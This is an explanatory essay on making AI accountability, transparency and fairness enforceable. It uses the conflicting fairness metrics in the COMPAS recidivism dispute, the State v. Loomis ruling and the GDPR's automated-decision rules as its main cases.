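# Turning accountability, transparency and fairness into enforceable requirements for opaque AI systems

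## Why ethical principles do not turn into requirements by themselves

In the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI), the principles of accountability, transparency and fairness apply above all to systems that organisations use to make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or bail. Accountability means that the organisation should answer for the results, transparency means that people should be able to find out how the system works, and fairness means that some groups should not be put at an unjustified disadvantage. Mittelstadt (2019) reports in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that at least 84 public and private initiatives had published statements of principle for AI by 2019. Few people object to the principles themselves.

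Ethical principles are hard to apply as they stand. A developer (the organisation that builds a system) cannot write "fair" into a program, and a judge cannot tell from the word alone whether a deployer (the organisation that uses the system on people) has done wrong. Both need a duty that a particular organisation owes, that an outsider can check, and that carries a penalty if breached. Turning a principle into such a duty takes technical knowledge and choices between values, and people who agree on the principle may well disagree about those choices.

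### Learned models and their inputs

Suppose a lender wants a program that scores loan applications. In the older way of building one, people write the rules: take off 40 points for a missed payment, add 10 for a steady job, refuse anybody who scores below 600. Such rules may be foolish or unjust, but whoever has the program can read them and object to a particular line. (With several hundred interacting rules this becomes hard too.)

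A machine-learning model gets its rules from data rather than from a programmer. To predict loan defaults, the developer collects records of past borrowers, each containing the facts on the application form and a label, "repaid" or "defaulted". A training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. The resulting formula turns a new application into a probability of default, and the lender chooses the cutoff above which it refuses. Such a model may use tens of thousands of features, and its operator need not understand the rules that training has produced, as Mittelstadt, Allo and colleagues pointed out in *The ethics of algorithms* (2016). In a deep neural network, which passes data through many layers of simple connected units, a single weight rarely corresponds to a reason a loan officer would recognise.

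Discrimination law forbids worse treatment on grounds of race, sex, age and certain other traits, known as protected characteristics, so a cautious lender will leave these out of the inputs, the facts that go into the formula. But a permitted input can act as a proxy for a protected characteristic. Where people of different races live in different districts, for example, a postcode carries a good deal of information about race. If race correlates with default in the lender's records, the training procedure will give weight to the postcode, even if nobody intended it. Leaving out a protected characteristic can also cause harm. *The Ethics of Algorithms* (Tsamados, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2021), an update of the 2016 review, gives the example of a model that predicts reoffending without data on sex. Because women reoffend less often than men, the model gives women risk scores that are too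 high.

### Six concerns, and two that matter most for enforcement

Mittelstadt, Allo and colleagues sorted the ethical problems of opaque AI systems into six types. Three concern the evidence an organisation acts on. Evidence is inconclusive when it consists of correlations with a margin of error, which may be too weak to justify refusing a particular applicant. It is inscrutable when people cannot follow how the data led to the conclusion. It is misguided when the underlying data were poor or slanted. For example, a bank that refused loans to a whole district for decades has few repayment records from that district to learn from.

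Outcomes can be unfair even when the evidence is sound, because an action can discriminate solely through its effect on a protected group. The review used "transformative effects" for changes that do no obvious harm to anyone but alter how a society sees and organises itself, such as the new categories into which profiling sorts people. The last heading, traceability, concerns the need to find both the cause and the person responsible when something goes wrong, and it applies to all the others. Mittelstadt and colleagues offered the map to organise a scattered debate and said explicitly that it does not solve the dilemmas it sorts.

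Inscrutable evidence and traceability are the most important headings for anyone who wants to enforce a principle, because a failure under either can hide failures under all the others.

Calls for transparency are meant to cure inscrutability. Transparency requires that people have access to information and that they can understand it. Publishing source code can provide access without understanding. For a learned model, the code mostly describes the training procedure, which may be the same for a credit model and a spam filter. The two models differ in their weights, but a refused applicant who is given the full file of weights still can't understand the system. It is just as easy to write a sentence about "your credit history" that everybody understands but nobody can compare with the system. Kroll (2018) concluded in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that disclosing code is neither necessary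 nor sufficient for understanding a system.

More disclosure can make matters worse, and Tsamados, Aggarwal and colleagues collected several ways this happens. Too much information overwhelms readers. Some applicants use what they learn to game the system, and those with better digital skills do so more successfully. When a company revises its system continuously, as Google does with its search algorithm, the description outsiders have is soon out of date. For these reasons, Tsamados and colleagues treat transparency as a condition for other goods, not as a good in itself. A demand for transparency has to specify who needs the information and which part of the system it is about.

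Traceability is difficult for a different reason. When a hand-written program fails, an investigator can trace the fault to a line of code and to whoever wrote or approved it. A learned model has no such line, and the fault may lie in records that a data broker sold to the developer, in the choice of what to predict, in weights that no person selected, or in the cutoff the deployer set. People ordinarily accept blame only for what they could foresee and control. This leaves a gap in responsibility, because nobody may have enough control over the system's behaviour to bear the blame for it. The developer can reply that it did not choose the model's rule, while the deployer can point out that someone else built the model.

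Organisations can exploit this gap. Tsamados and colleagues cite a case that the philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham describe as "agency laundering", or distancing oneself from a wrong by blaming the algorithm. The news organisation ProPublica found that Facebook's advertising system offered "Jew hater" as a target category, with more than 2,200 members. Facebook answered that algorithms had generated the category from what users typed into their profiles, and that it had never intended or anticipated such a use. Even if both statements were true, Facebook had built the system that turned profile entries into target categories, and sold advertisements through it.

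One remedy, proposed by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, is to assign full moral responsibility by default to every agent that causally contributed to the outcome, and to let individual agents rebut it. Floridi separates this responsibility from intention and punishment because its purpose is to get mistakes corrected throughout the network. This may be sensible ethics, but a regulator would find it hard to use because holding everyone fully responsible doesn't establish who must do what, or by when.

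The 2016 review left open how to put transparency into practice, how to audit systems whose rules change as they learn, and how to share responsibility among many people and programs. The European Union had just adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Mittelstadt and colleagues thought could prove toothless or powerful, depending on how lawyers interpreted it.

For the 2021 update, Tsamados and colleagues searched the literature from November 2016 to March 2020, found 4,891 distinct papers and reviewed 118 of them in full. They kept all six headings. By then there were many more proposals, including data sheets that record where a dataset came from, impact assessments, audits, and software from Google and IBM for inspecting models, but developers had little obligation to adopt them. Developers seldom published documentation and had no agreed format for it, and one survey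 had counted up to 21 definitions of fairness, many of them inconsistent with one another.

### What medicine has and AI development lacks

Mittelstadt's 2019 paper offers an explanation for this by comparing AI development with medicine. Statements of AI ethics had converged on a few principles much like the four of medical ethics, and others had welcomed the convergence. The European Commission's expert group, for instance, lists respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Mittelstadt argues that principles work in medicine because of four supports that AI development lacks.

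Doctors share the aim of improving their patients' health, and they have a legal fiduciary duty to put patients' interests first. A private AI developer owes its principal duty to shareholders, and the people its system scores are usually not its customers. Medicine's long professional history has also produced detailed accounts of good and negligent conduct. AI developers come from many disciplines, and their professional associations' codes are short and abstract by comparison. Hospitals put principles into practice through ethics committees, licensing boards and precedents, so a doctor at the bedside hardly ever reasons directly from "beneficence". A negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise, whereas a software engineer expelled from a professional body can keep working.

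Studies of codes of ethics suggest that principles need enforcement to change behaviour. Mittelstadt cites a study which found that the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, one of the largest bodies in the field, had little effect on the everyday decisions of software engineers and students. He also cites a meta-analysis across occupations, which found that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes had an effect only where organisations had built them into their culture and actively enforced them.

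The contrast with medicine may be less deep than Mittelstadt makes it, since hospitals also have budgets and drug companies have shareholders. He answers, correctly, that strict regulation keeps those pressures in check, but this suggests that the regulation matters more than the shared aim. His own history of medicine also supports this view. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the Nazi experiments on human beings, and the US National Research Act of 1974 followed the exposure of abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. Medicine owes part of its professional ethics to courts and legislatures. If so, AI ethics could still work without a settled profession, provided that the law imposes the duties that the profession does not. Mittelstadt accepts this possibility, and would count the approach through principles as a success if it led to a regulatory framework with clear duties towards users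 and data subjects.

The missing methods are harder to supply by statute. Mittelstadt describes moving from principle to practice as specification, in which people narrow a principle to a norm and then the norm to a concrete requirement. Logic alone does not settle either step, because each depends on facts about the technology and the setting and requires a new decision about values. Agreement on the principle therefore does not justify the final requirement, so whoever proposes that requirement has to defend each step separately.

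*From What to How*, a 2019 overview by Jessica Morley and colleagues, surveys methods for translating principles into practice. Mittelstadt, who draws on that overview, observes that such methods have mostly stayed in universities, where researchers have time for ethical questions. Most of the methods are also procedural. They bring values and affected people into the design process, but they cannot show how far the finished product embodies a given value.

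### Fair lending, specified twice

Suppose everyone agrees that lending should be fair, and the task is to specify what that requires. A bank receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, A and B, and has a model that predicts each applicant's probability of default. The predicted probability is below 10 per cent for 600 applicants in group A and 400 in group B.

One narrower version of the principle is that equal risks deserve equal treatment. The matching requirement is that the bank apply a single cutoff to everybody and ignore group membership. With the cutoff at 10 per cent, the bank approves 60 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B.

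Fairness can also mean that both groups should have equal access to credit, which requires equal approval rates. If the bank wants to make 1,000 loans, it must approve 500 from each group. It then turns away 100 applicants from group A whom it would have accepted under the single cutoff, and lends to 100 from group B whose predicted risk is above 10 per cent.

The bank cannot comply with both requirements. Suppose F<sub>A</sub>(c) and F<sub>B</sub>(c) are the shares of groups A and B whose predicted risk is below a cutoff c. A single cutoff produces equal approval rates only if F<sub>A</sub>(c) = F<sub>B</sub>(c), and if the groups differ in predicted risk, this may hold only when the bank approves everybody or nobody. Both requirements resemble definitions of fairness that Tsamados and colleagues list, and the conflict is one case of a more general incompatibility between fairness formulas.

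Both requirements are defensible. The single cutoff reflects the idea that a bank should judge people on their own prospects, while equal approval rates reflect the idea that the gap in risk is partly a product of past exclusion, which the bank ought not to pass on. The choice also depends on facts. Kroll warns that raising the scores of a group that a lender has underrated may still hurt the group if the extra loans go to members who then default, and he sees something similar in the marketing of risky home loans to American minorities before the 2008 crisis. But agreement that lending should be fair does not determine which requirement the bank should follow, and a developer who has to pick one settles a political question, perhaps without noticing.

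### Where opacity comes from

A requirement also needs evidence, which is hard to obtain when a system is opaque. A system is opaque to a person who cannot follow how it gets from input to output. In *How the machine thinks* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and the way machine learning itself works at the scale organisations use it.

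Distinguishing these kinds of opacity is useful because they have different remedies. If a lender keeps its model secret, a court can order disclosure. If the applicant cannot understand what the lender discloses, an expert can interpret it for them. If the model is too large for even an expert to follow, the remaining options are to use a simpler model or study the system's behaviour from outside. A firm that wants to keep its model secret has an incentive to claim that it is too complex to understand.

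Kroll thinks that no system is wholly inscrutable and that people are far too ready to accept complexity as a reason a system cannot be understood. He argues that every organisation that uses a system has built or bought it for a purpose, measured it in some way and decided that it was good enough. Outsiders can demand the reasons for that decision even if they cannot interpret the model's weights. An advertising company may be unable to explain why a particular person saw a particular advertisement, but it knows enough about click rates to spend heavily on the system. Investigators can therefore ask which goals the developer set, what alternatives it rejected and how it tested the result, and they can compare inputs, outputs and outcomes.

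This seems right as a reply to the developer who pleads ignorance, and it tells regulators where to look, but it helps the refused applicant less. A model may serve the bank's purpose by cutting losses on the whole portfolio and still be quite wrong about her. This does not persuade Kroll, who thinks an individual right to explanation diverts attention from effects on groups. But a person who wants to contest a refusal has a different need from a regulator who wants to see the pattern.

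When developers build a system by running a learning procedure over whatever data is available, they may have made hardly any judgement about whether the system was fit for its purpose, which leaves little to examine. Kroll calls this malpractice, but malpractice presupposes a standard of care, which Mittelstadt finds missing in software engineering. Someone would have to write that standard before a charge of malpractice could succeed.

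### Are people any more transparent?

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) also question the demand for transparency. The 2016 review had contrasted algorithms with human decision-makers, who can in principle state their reasons. Zerilli and colleagues answer that people readily state reasons but are often mistaken about them, because much of a decision happens below the level of conscious belief and the explanation is a later rationalisation. They quote a researcher who says that human credit checkers are apt to favour a well-dressed young applicant over an unshaven one. (Kroll uses nearly the same example for the opposite purpose, arguing that a credit model that relied on clothing should fail validation.) A committee of the British House of Lords had called it unacceptable to deploy AI with a substantial impact on a person's life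 unless the system could generate a full explanation of its decisions. Zerilli and colleagues consider this a double standard, because no judge or loan officer could meet it.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, puts their reasoning into premises, in roughly this form:

1. Opaque AI is no less transparent than human decision-makers are.
2. If that is so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent.
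3. Therefore the worry is a mistake.

The first premise has some merit. Models are even easier to examine in one respect, since an examiner can rerun the same application with one fact changed, which nobody can do with a loan officer. The second premise is doubtful. Two decision-makers can be equally opaque without either being transparent enough, and the comparison could just as well justify stricter demands on people. How much transparency a decision-maker owes also depends on what other checks it faces. A loan officer has a supervisor, can answer a follow-up question and may lose her job. Her prejudices affect only the applicants she handles, while a model with the same prejudice applies it in every branch. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh also defend a higher standard for algorithms in some situations.

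Part of the public's unease may nonetheless come from people's mistaken belief that they understand how humans make decisions. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think this belief is why people object to opaque algorithms more than to opaque humans, as Young (2022) reports for the British Psychological Society.

Only the double-standard argument's point about the form of explanations survives. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to the kind of explanation people give each other for their actions, one that covers why this outcome occurred rather than another and the few factors that mattered most. For a refused applicant, this is very likely better than a description of the network's inner workings. But as with human reasons, a short and sensible explanation can be false. Kroll notes that systems also produce explanations for their wrong answers, and that people tend to believe a machine's output.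 Someone other than the applicant therefore has to be able to check the explanation against the system.

### The parts of an enforceable requirement

The political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability in 2007 as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, and the forum can question the actor, pass judgement and ensure that consequences follow. Openness alone is not enough for accountability. Kroll points out that an audit can have complete data and reveal an obvious fault, yet lead to nothing because the authorities do not act.

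Under Bovens's definition, an enforceable requirement needs five parts. It must name an actor who owes the duty and a forum that checks compliance. For the forum's judgement, it must set a standard that a test can show the actor to have met or missed. For the actor's explanation, it must require evidence that the forum can obtain. It must also set a consequence for breach. "Lend fairly" perhaps hints at the actor but lacks the other four parts. "A bank must apply one cutoff to all applicants, keep every score for five years and hand the records to the banking regulator on request, or pay a fine" contains all five. A requirement with all five parts may still be the wrong one, as the bank with groups A and B shows.

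An oversight body can have full access to evidence without being independent of the company it reviews. Tsamados and colleagues recount that DeepMind Health, the medical arm of Google's AI laboratory, set up an Independent Review Panel and gave it unfettered access to the company. On paper, the panel had better evidence than most regulators see, but it depended on the company it was reviewing, and Google halted it in 2019.

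## The COMPAS risk score: fairness has several definitions that conflict

Criminal courts are independent, unlike DeepMind's review panel, and their judgments are binding. American courts still struggled with COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. They did not have the formula behind its scores or an agreed test of whether the scores were fair.

### What COMPAS scores

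Northpointe, now called equivant, developed COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) in the 1990s. It had assessed more than a million offenders by 2018, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers*. Its input comes from 137 questions. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, a scholarly comparison of such tools, gives as examples whether the defendant's parents have been to prison and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. COMPAS scores each defendant from 1 to 10 on several risks, including general reoffending and violent reoffending. It labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

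A score of 8 places the defendant high on a scale that COMPAS builds from a comparison group, but it does not mean an 80 per cent chance of reoffending. Corrections departments first used such tools to plan supervision and treatment, and the tools' use then spread to decisions about pretrial release and sentencing.

### ProPublica's analysis and the developer's reply

In May 2016 ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores with what defendants later did. ProPublica's reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. To compare errors, they used 7,214 defendants with a full two years of records and treated every score above 4 as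 a prediction of reoffending.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, scored low | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, scored medium or high | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, scored low | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, scored medium or high | 1,369 | 505 |

ProPublica grouped the defendants by whether they went on to reoffend. Of the 1,795 black defendants who did not reoffend, 805 had a medium or high score, a false positive rate of 45 per cent. The rate for white defendants was 23 per cent, so black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to be given a mistaken score that could lead to them losing their freedom. The false negative rate, the share of reoffenders with a low score, was 28 per cent for black defendants and 48 per cent for white ones.

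Northpointe grouped the defendants by score. Among those with a medium or high score, 63 per cent of black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants reoffended. By this measure, a score meant about the same risk for both groups, so a judge had no reason to interpret it differently by race. Both calculations are correct and use the same four numbers for each group.

The data measure reoffending by arrests, so where police patrol one group more heavily, its members will appear to reoffend more. ProPublica also made a mistake in assembling the data, which raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). The mistake distorts the percentages that Northpointe's reply depends on, but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates.

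### Three definitions of fairness

A fairness metric is a formula that compares a system's results or errors across groups. The COMPAS dispute involved three such metrics, which Chouldechova (2017) defined precisely in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*.

A score is calibrated if people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in each group. It has predictive parity at a chosen cutoff if people above that cutoff reoffend at the same rate in each group. It has error rate balance if both groups have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate.

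A score can be calibrated without satisfying predictive parity, though the two sound nearly identical. Suppose people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in both groups, but the flagged members of one group mostly score 10 while those of the other mostly score 5. A larger share of the first group's flagged members will then reoffend.

In the Broward data, Chouldechova found COMPAS approximately calibrated by race. It also had predictive parity for cutoffs of 4 and above. It failed error rate balance across the whole range of cutoffs, including the cutoff of 7 that some of ProPublica's critics preferred. (The equal approval rates in the lending example correspond to a fourth metric, statistical parity, which Chouldechova sets aside as hard to justify for predictions of crime.)

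### Why a tool cannot satisfy them all

Take a group of N people, and let p be the proportion who reoffend, known as the base rate. The tool flags some of the group as high risk. Three quantities describe how well it does:

- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the proportion of flagged people who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the proportion of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag.
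- FPR, the false positive rate, is the proportion of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags.

There are pN reoffenders, and the tool flags a share 1 − FNR of them, which makes pN(1 − FNR) correct flags. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

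If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, the last two factors are the same for both. The first factor depends only on the base rate, so groups with different base rates must have different false positive rates unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly.

Here is the calculation for two groups of 100 people, with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in both:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 50 | 30 |
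| Reoffenders flagged | 30 | 18 |
| All people flagged | 50 | 30 |
| Flagged wrongly | 20 | 12 |
| Do not reoffend | 50 | 70 |
| False positive rate | 20/50 = 0.40 | 12/70 = 0.17 |

A developer must give something up to close this gap. Raising group B's false positive rate to 0.40 means flagging 28 of its non-reoffenders instead of 12. Only 18 of the 46 people flagged in group B, or 39 per cent, would then reoffend, compared with 60 per cent in group A. The developer could instead lower group A's rate to 0.17 and keep the PPV at 0.6, but the tool would then catch only about 13 of the group's 50 reoffenders. In Broward County the base rates were 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants, so any tool with predictive parity would have had some imbalance in error rates.

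*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related theorem about scores that state a probability. It considers three conditions. The first is calibration within each group, so that 30 per cent of the people in each group with a score of 0.3 reoffend. The second is that people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who do reoffend also have the same average score in both groups. All three can hold together only if the base rates are equal or the available facts settle for certain who will reoffend. A score can come close to meeting all three only in a situation close to one of these exceptions. The proof applies however the scores are produced, including by a panel of human judges.

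### Choosing a definition

These results mean that no risk score can meet a legal requirement to be fair by every definition at once, unless base rates match across groups. A legislature can still choose one definition and give its reasons. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend one definition over another.

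The reasons depend on what a high score leads to. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives the maximum penalty to everyone above the cutoff and the minimum to everyone else. Among people who would not have reoffended, the gap in average penalty between the groups then equals the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a flag means twelve months in jail and no flag means release, non-reoffenders serve an average of 4.8 months in group A and 2.1 months in group B. This is a strong argument for attending to error rates when scores lead to punishment, but a weaker one when a high score brings extra help, as with the tool that the federal courts use to plan supervision after conviction.

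Calibration has a different justification. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if a score of 7 meant a higher risk for one race than for another, a judge who knew this would have an incentive to take race into account. A legislature might reasonably require calibration and also limit the penalties that can follow from a high score. The error rates would remain unequal but do less harm.

Whichever metric the law adopts, auditors have to measure it on a limited number of people. The usual audit compares a single figure with a fixed threshold, such as the four-fifths rule for selection rates in American employment law. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that this produces false alarms in small groups and misses real disparities in large ones. A false positive rate of 40 per cent has a margin of error of roughly 30 percentage points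 if it is based on ten people, and 3 points if it is based on a thousand. Ferrara proposes statistical tests that adapt to the size of the group and report the smallest disparity they could have detected. The gap of 21 points in Broward County has a margin of about 3 points, so chance does not explain it. A narrower group, such as young women of one race in one county, may have too few cases for any finding, and a legal standard would have to provide for that.

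Ferrara also warns that equal results can hide unequal treatment. A model may count one feature in a group's favour and another against it, so that the effects cancel out in the group's totals while individual members still gain or lose.

### State v. Loomis

The leading American case on COMPAS, the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), was mainly about secrecy. Prosecutors believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. The presentence report, which gives the judge background on the offender, included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk on all three scales. It also included an instruction that the scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether an offender goes to prison.

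The prosecutor relied on the scores anyway. The judge cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history on supervision, when ruling out probation. The judge then imposed consecutive sentences totaling eleven years, six of them in confinement.

Loomis argued that this violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, which includes a right to be sentenced on accurate information. Northpointe treated its formula as a trade secret and did not disclose how it weighed the answers, so he could not check whether the scores were accurate. He compared himself to the defendant in *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), whose death sentence rested partly on a report his lawyers had not seen.

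The Wisconsin Supreme Court thought the comparison imperfect because Loomis had the same report as the judge and could verify the 21 questions and answers it listed about his record, such as his twelve previous arrests. But a defendant can confirm that he has twelve arrests without learning how many points the formula added for them, or whether that number was justified. Loomis's expert witness testified that the judge did not even know whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin, New York or California.

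Loomis also objected that COMPAS took his sex into account. The court replied that this made predictions more accurate for both sexes. ProPublica's figures give this some support. In Broward County, 47.5 per cent of the women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2 per cent of the men. The county did not use the separate version that Northpointe offered for women, so the same label overstated women's risk. But in Wisconsin the parties could not agree on how COMPAS used sex, because the method was secret.

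The court upheld the sentence and allowed judges to go on considering the scores, within limits. A score may help a judge to divert a low-risk offender from prison or to set the terms of supervision. It may not determine whether an offender goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor on whether supervision in the community would be safe. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. In place of disclosure, the court required every presentence report with a COMPAS score to list these limits and to carry five written cautions:

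- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
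- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions by corrections departments, not for sentencing.

### What a judge can do with the warning

Telling a judge that the weights are secret gives the judge no way to correct a score that is too high. The caution about race is even harder to act on, because it contains no figures and does not distinguish between unequal error rates and a score that means different things for different races. A judge persuaded by ProPublica might want to discount a high score for a black defendant. But Northpointe's figures suggest that the score means much the same for both races, and Chief Justice Roggensack notes in her concurring opinion that a sentence imposed in reliance on race would violate due process. The judge can safely do no more than trust the score less for every defendant, and the warning gives no guidance on how much less.

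The limits on use are also difficult to enforce. A judge may use the score to help decide whether an offender can live safely under supervision, but not to determine whether to send him to prison, and the two questions are very close. COMPAS scores depend largely on criminal history, which the judge has already read, so a judge who followed the score will usually have other reasons to cite. In Loomis's case the sentencing judge said afterwards that the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS, and the court accepted this. An appeal court can check that the warning is in the file, but it can hardly check how much the score influenced the judge.

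So the court created a requirement that can be verified, but compliance depends on the wording of a report and has no bearing on the quality of the score. Justice Abrahamson, who also concurred, wanted judges to evaluate the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record, which would at least give an appeal court some reasoning to review. She recalled that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and received few answers, and that the court had then refused Northpointe's request to file a brief. A trial judge with a page of cautions is unlikely to understand the tool any better. The court could have required disclosure to a defence expert, under a duty of confidence, before the score could be used.

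### Whether the formula needs to be complicated

Secrecy would be easier to defend if the hidden formula predicted much better than a public one. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, then at Dartmouth College, used the Broward data to compare COMPAS with human predictions. They recruited 400 people online and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants that included details such as sex, age, current charge and previous offences. After each prediction, participants learned whether they had been right. They averaged 62 per cent accuracy, against 65 per cent for COMPAS, and pooling their answers raised the figure to 67 per cent. According to a Wired report in the AI Incident Database, the pooled answers, given without knowledge of race, had a false positive rate of 37 per cent for black defendants and 27 per cent for white ones. The human predictions thus showed the same kind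 of imbalance as the software's, as one would expect from the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues.

Dressel and Farid also built a simple statistical model that used only age and the number of previous convictions. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*, it performed almost identically to COMPAS in accuracy and bias. Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018) reports that a team led by the Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin had already obtained a similar result with a few rules about age, sex and previous convictions, short enough to fit on a business card.

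Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models, which a person can read and follow. The alternative is to keep an opaque model and use a separate method to explain its output afterwards. Such a post-hoc explanation cannot match the model in every case, because then it could replace the model. With a short list of rules, Loomis could have seen which rule applied to him and argued that it was a bad one. The systematic review *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice* gives Rudin's view some support. It found that logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted factors, predicts reoffending about as well as more complex techniques.

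Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues objected strongly to Dressel and Farid's experiment. In *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, they argued that it had given participants an advantage over real judges. The participants read descriptions containing almost nothing except facts known to predict reoffending, and feedback trained them as they went along. Real judges face long files full of irrelevant detail and rarely learn how their predictions turned out. Holsinger and colleagues also pointed out that COMPAS had beaten the average participant by a statistically significant margin, and that such tools, unlike a model built on age and convictions, can help probation officers find treatable problems such as addiction.

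Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, tested the first two objections with 645 participants and four sets of data. Under conditions like the original ones they obtained nearly the same result, with 64 per cent for people and 65 per cent for COMPAS. The picture changed when they asked about violent reoffending, which only 11 per cent of defendants went on to commit. COMPAS was then right in 89 per cent of cases, people with feedback in 83 per cent and people without it in 60 per cent. (Predicting that nobody would reoffend would also have scored 89 per cent, so this says more about the weakness of the participants than the strength of the tool.)

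They also ran a fairer test on data from another risk tool, with longer descriptions and no feedback. In one dataset, 58 per cent of those who reoffended were in the half of offenders that participants considered riskiest, while 74 per cent were in the half that the tool rated riskiest. Dressel and Farid's original claim about lay people therefore holds only under narrow conditions, and judges probably do predict worse than a good formula.

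These findings do not justify keeping a formula secret. Lin and colleagues fitted their own logistic regressions to the same facts, and these generally did as well as the commercial tools or better. In the test with longer descriptions, their model placed 80 per cent of reoffenders in the riskiest half. More information did improve its ranking, so two facts may not always be enough, but a defence expert can still check a formula with fifteen published weights. Equivant responded to Dressel and Farid that COMPAS uses only six data points to make its predictions, which makes it harder to claim that the formula is too complex to explain.

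An interpretable model would have resolved Loomis's first complaint but not the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe, because the two-variable model also has unequal error rates.

### The present legal position

A decade after *Loomis*, American law still imposes few conditions on risk scores at sentencing. Slobogin (2026) reports in *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* that courts often ignore the ordinary rules of evidence at sentencing, in bail hearings and when committing people to institutions. Those rules include the Daubert test, named after a 1993 Supreme Court case, which requires expert evidence to use reliable methods and fit the facts of the case. Loomis argued that COMPAS would fail this test, but the Wisconsin court declined to consider the argument because the state's rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing. Expert evidence in a claim for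 damages can therefore face a stricter scientific check than a risk score used to sentence someone to prison.

Courts in Virginia, Tennessee and Indiana have gone to the other extreme and excluded expert testimony about risk because it concerned groups and not the defendant. Slobogin considers this a mistake, since nearly all expert knowledge about people comes from studying other people. He finds support in *Diaz v. United States*, in which the US Supreme Court allowed an expert to testify about what most drug couriers know. In his view, the important question is whether the people studied resemble the defendant. He criticises the *Loomis* court for permitting the use of COMPAS even though it noticed that nobody had validated the tool in Wisconsin. The trade-secret ruling also made it harder to find out who was in the comparison group.

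Slobogin proposes that a legislature, agency or appeal court approve each tool for a whole jurisdiction, with help from a body independent of the developer, and that approved tools be audited periodically. The review would cover how well the tool separates high-risk from low-risk people, how closely its predicted rates match actual ones, whether it is up to date, and whether different assessors reach the same result. The trial judge would check only that the assessor had applied the tool properly to the defendant. A court would exclude a score from an invalid tool, whereas Wisconsin admits it with a warning.

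Slobogin lets courts and legislators decide how accurate a tool must be. They would also have to decide whether to add a test of fairness between groups, because his four criteria for accuracy do not include equal error rates. A tool with a gap in error rates as wide as the one in Broward County could meet all four.

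## Europe's right to an explanation of a credit score

Loomis had no legal right to learn how COMPAS weighed the answers about him, but the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people more protection. Since May 2018, it has entitled them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company refuses them credit because of an automated score. Lawyers disagreed about whether those words create a right to an explanation until the EU's highest court decided two cases about credit scores.

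### What the regulation provides

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. Automated processing includes profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict such things as a person's health, reliability or economic situation.

A company may still take such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and sets safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, express their view and contest the decision.

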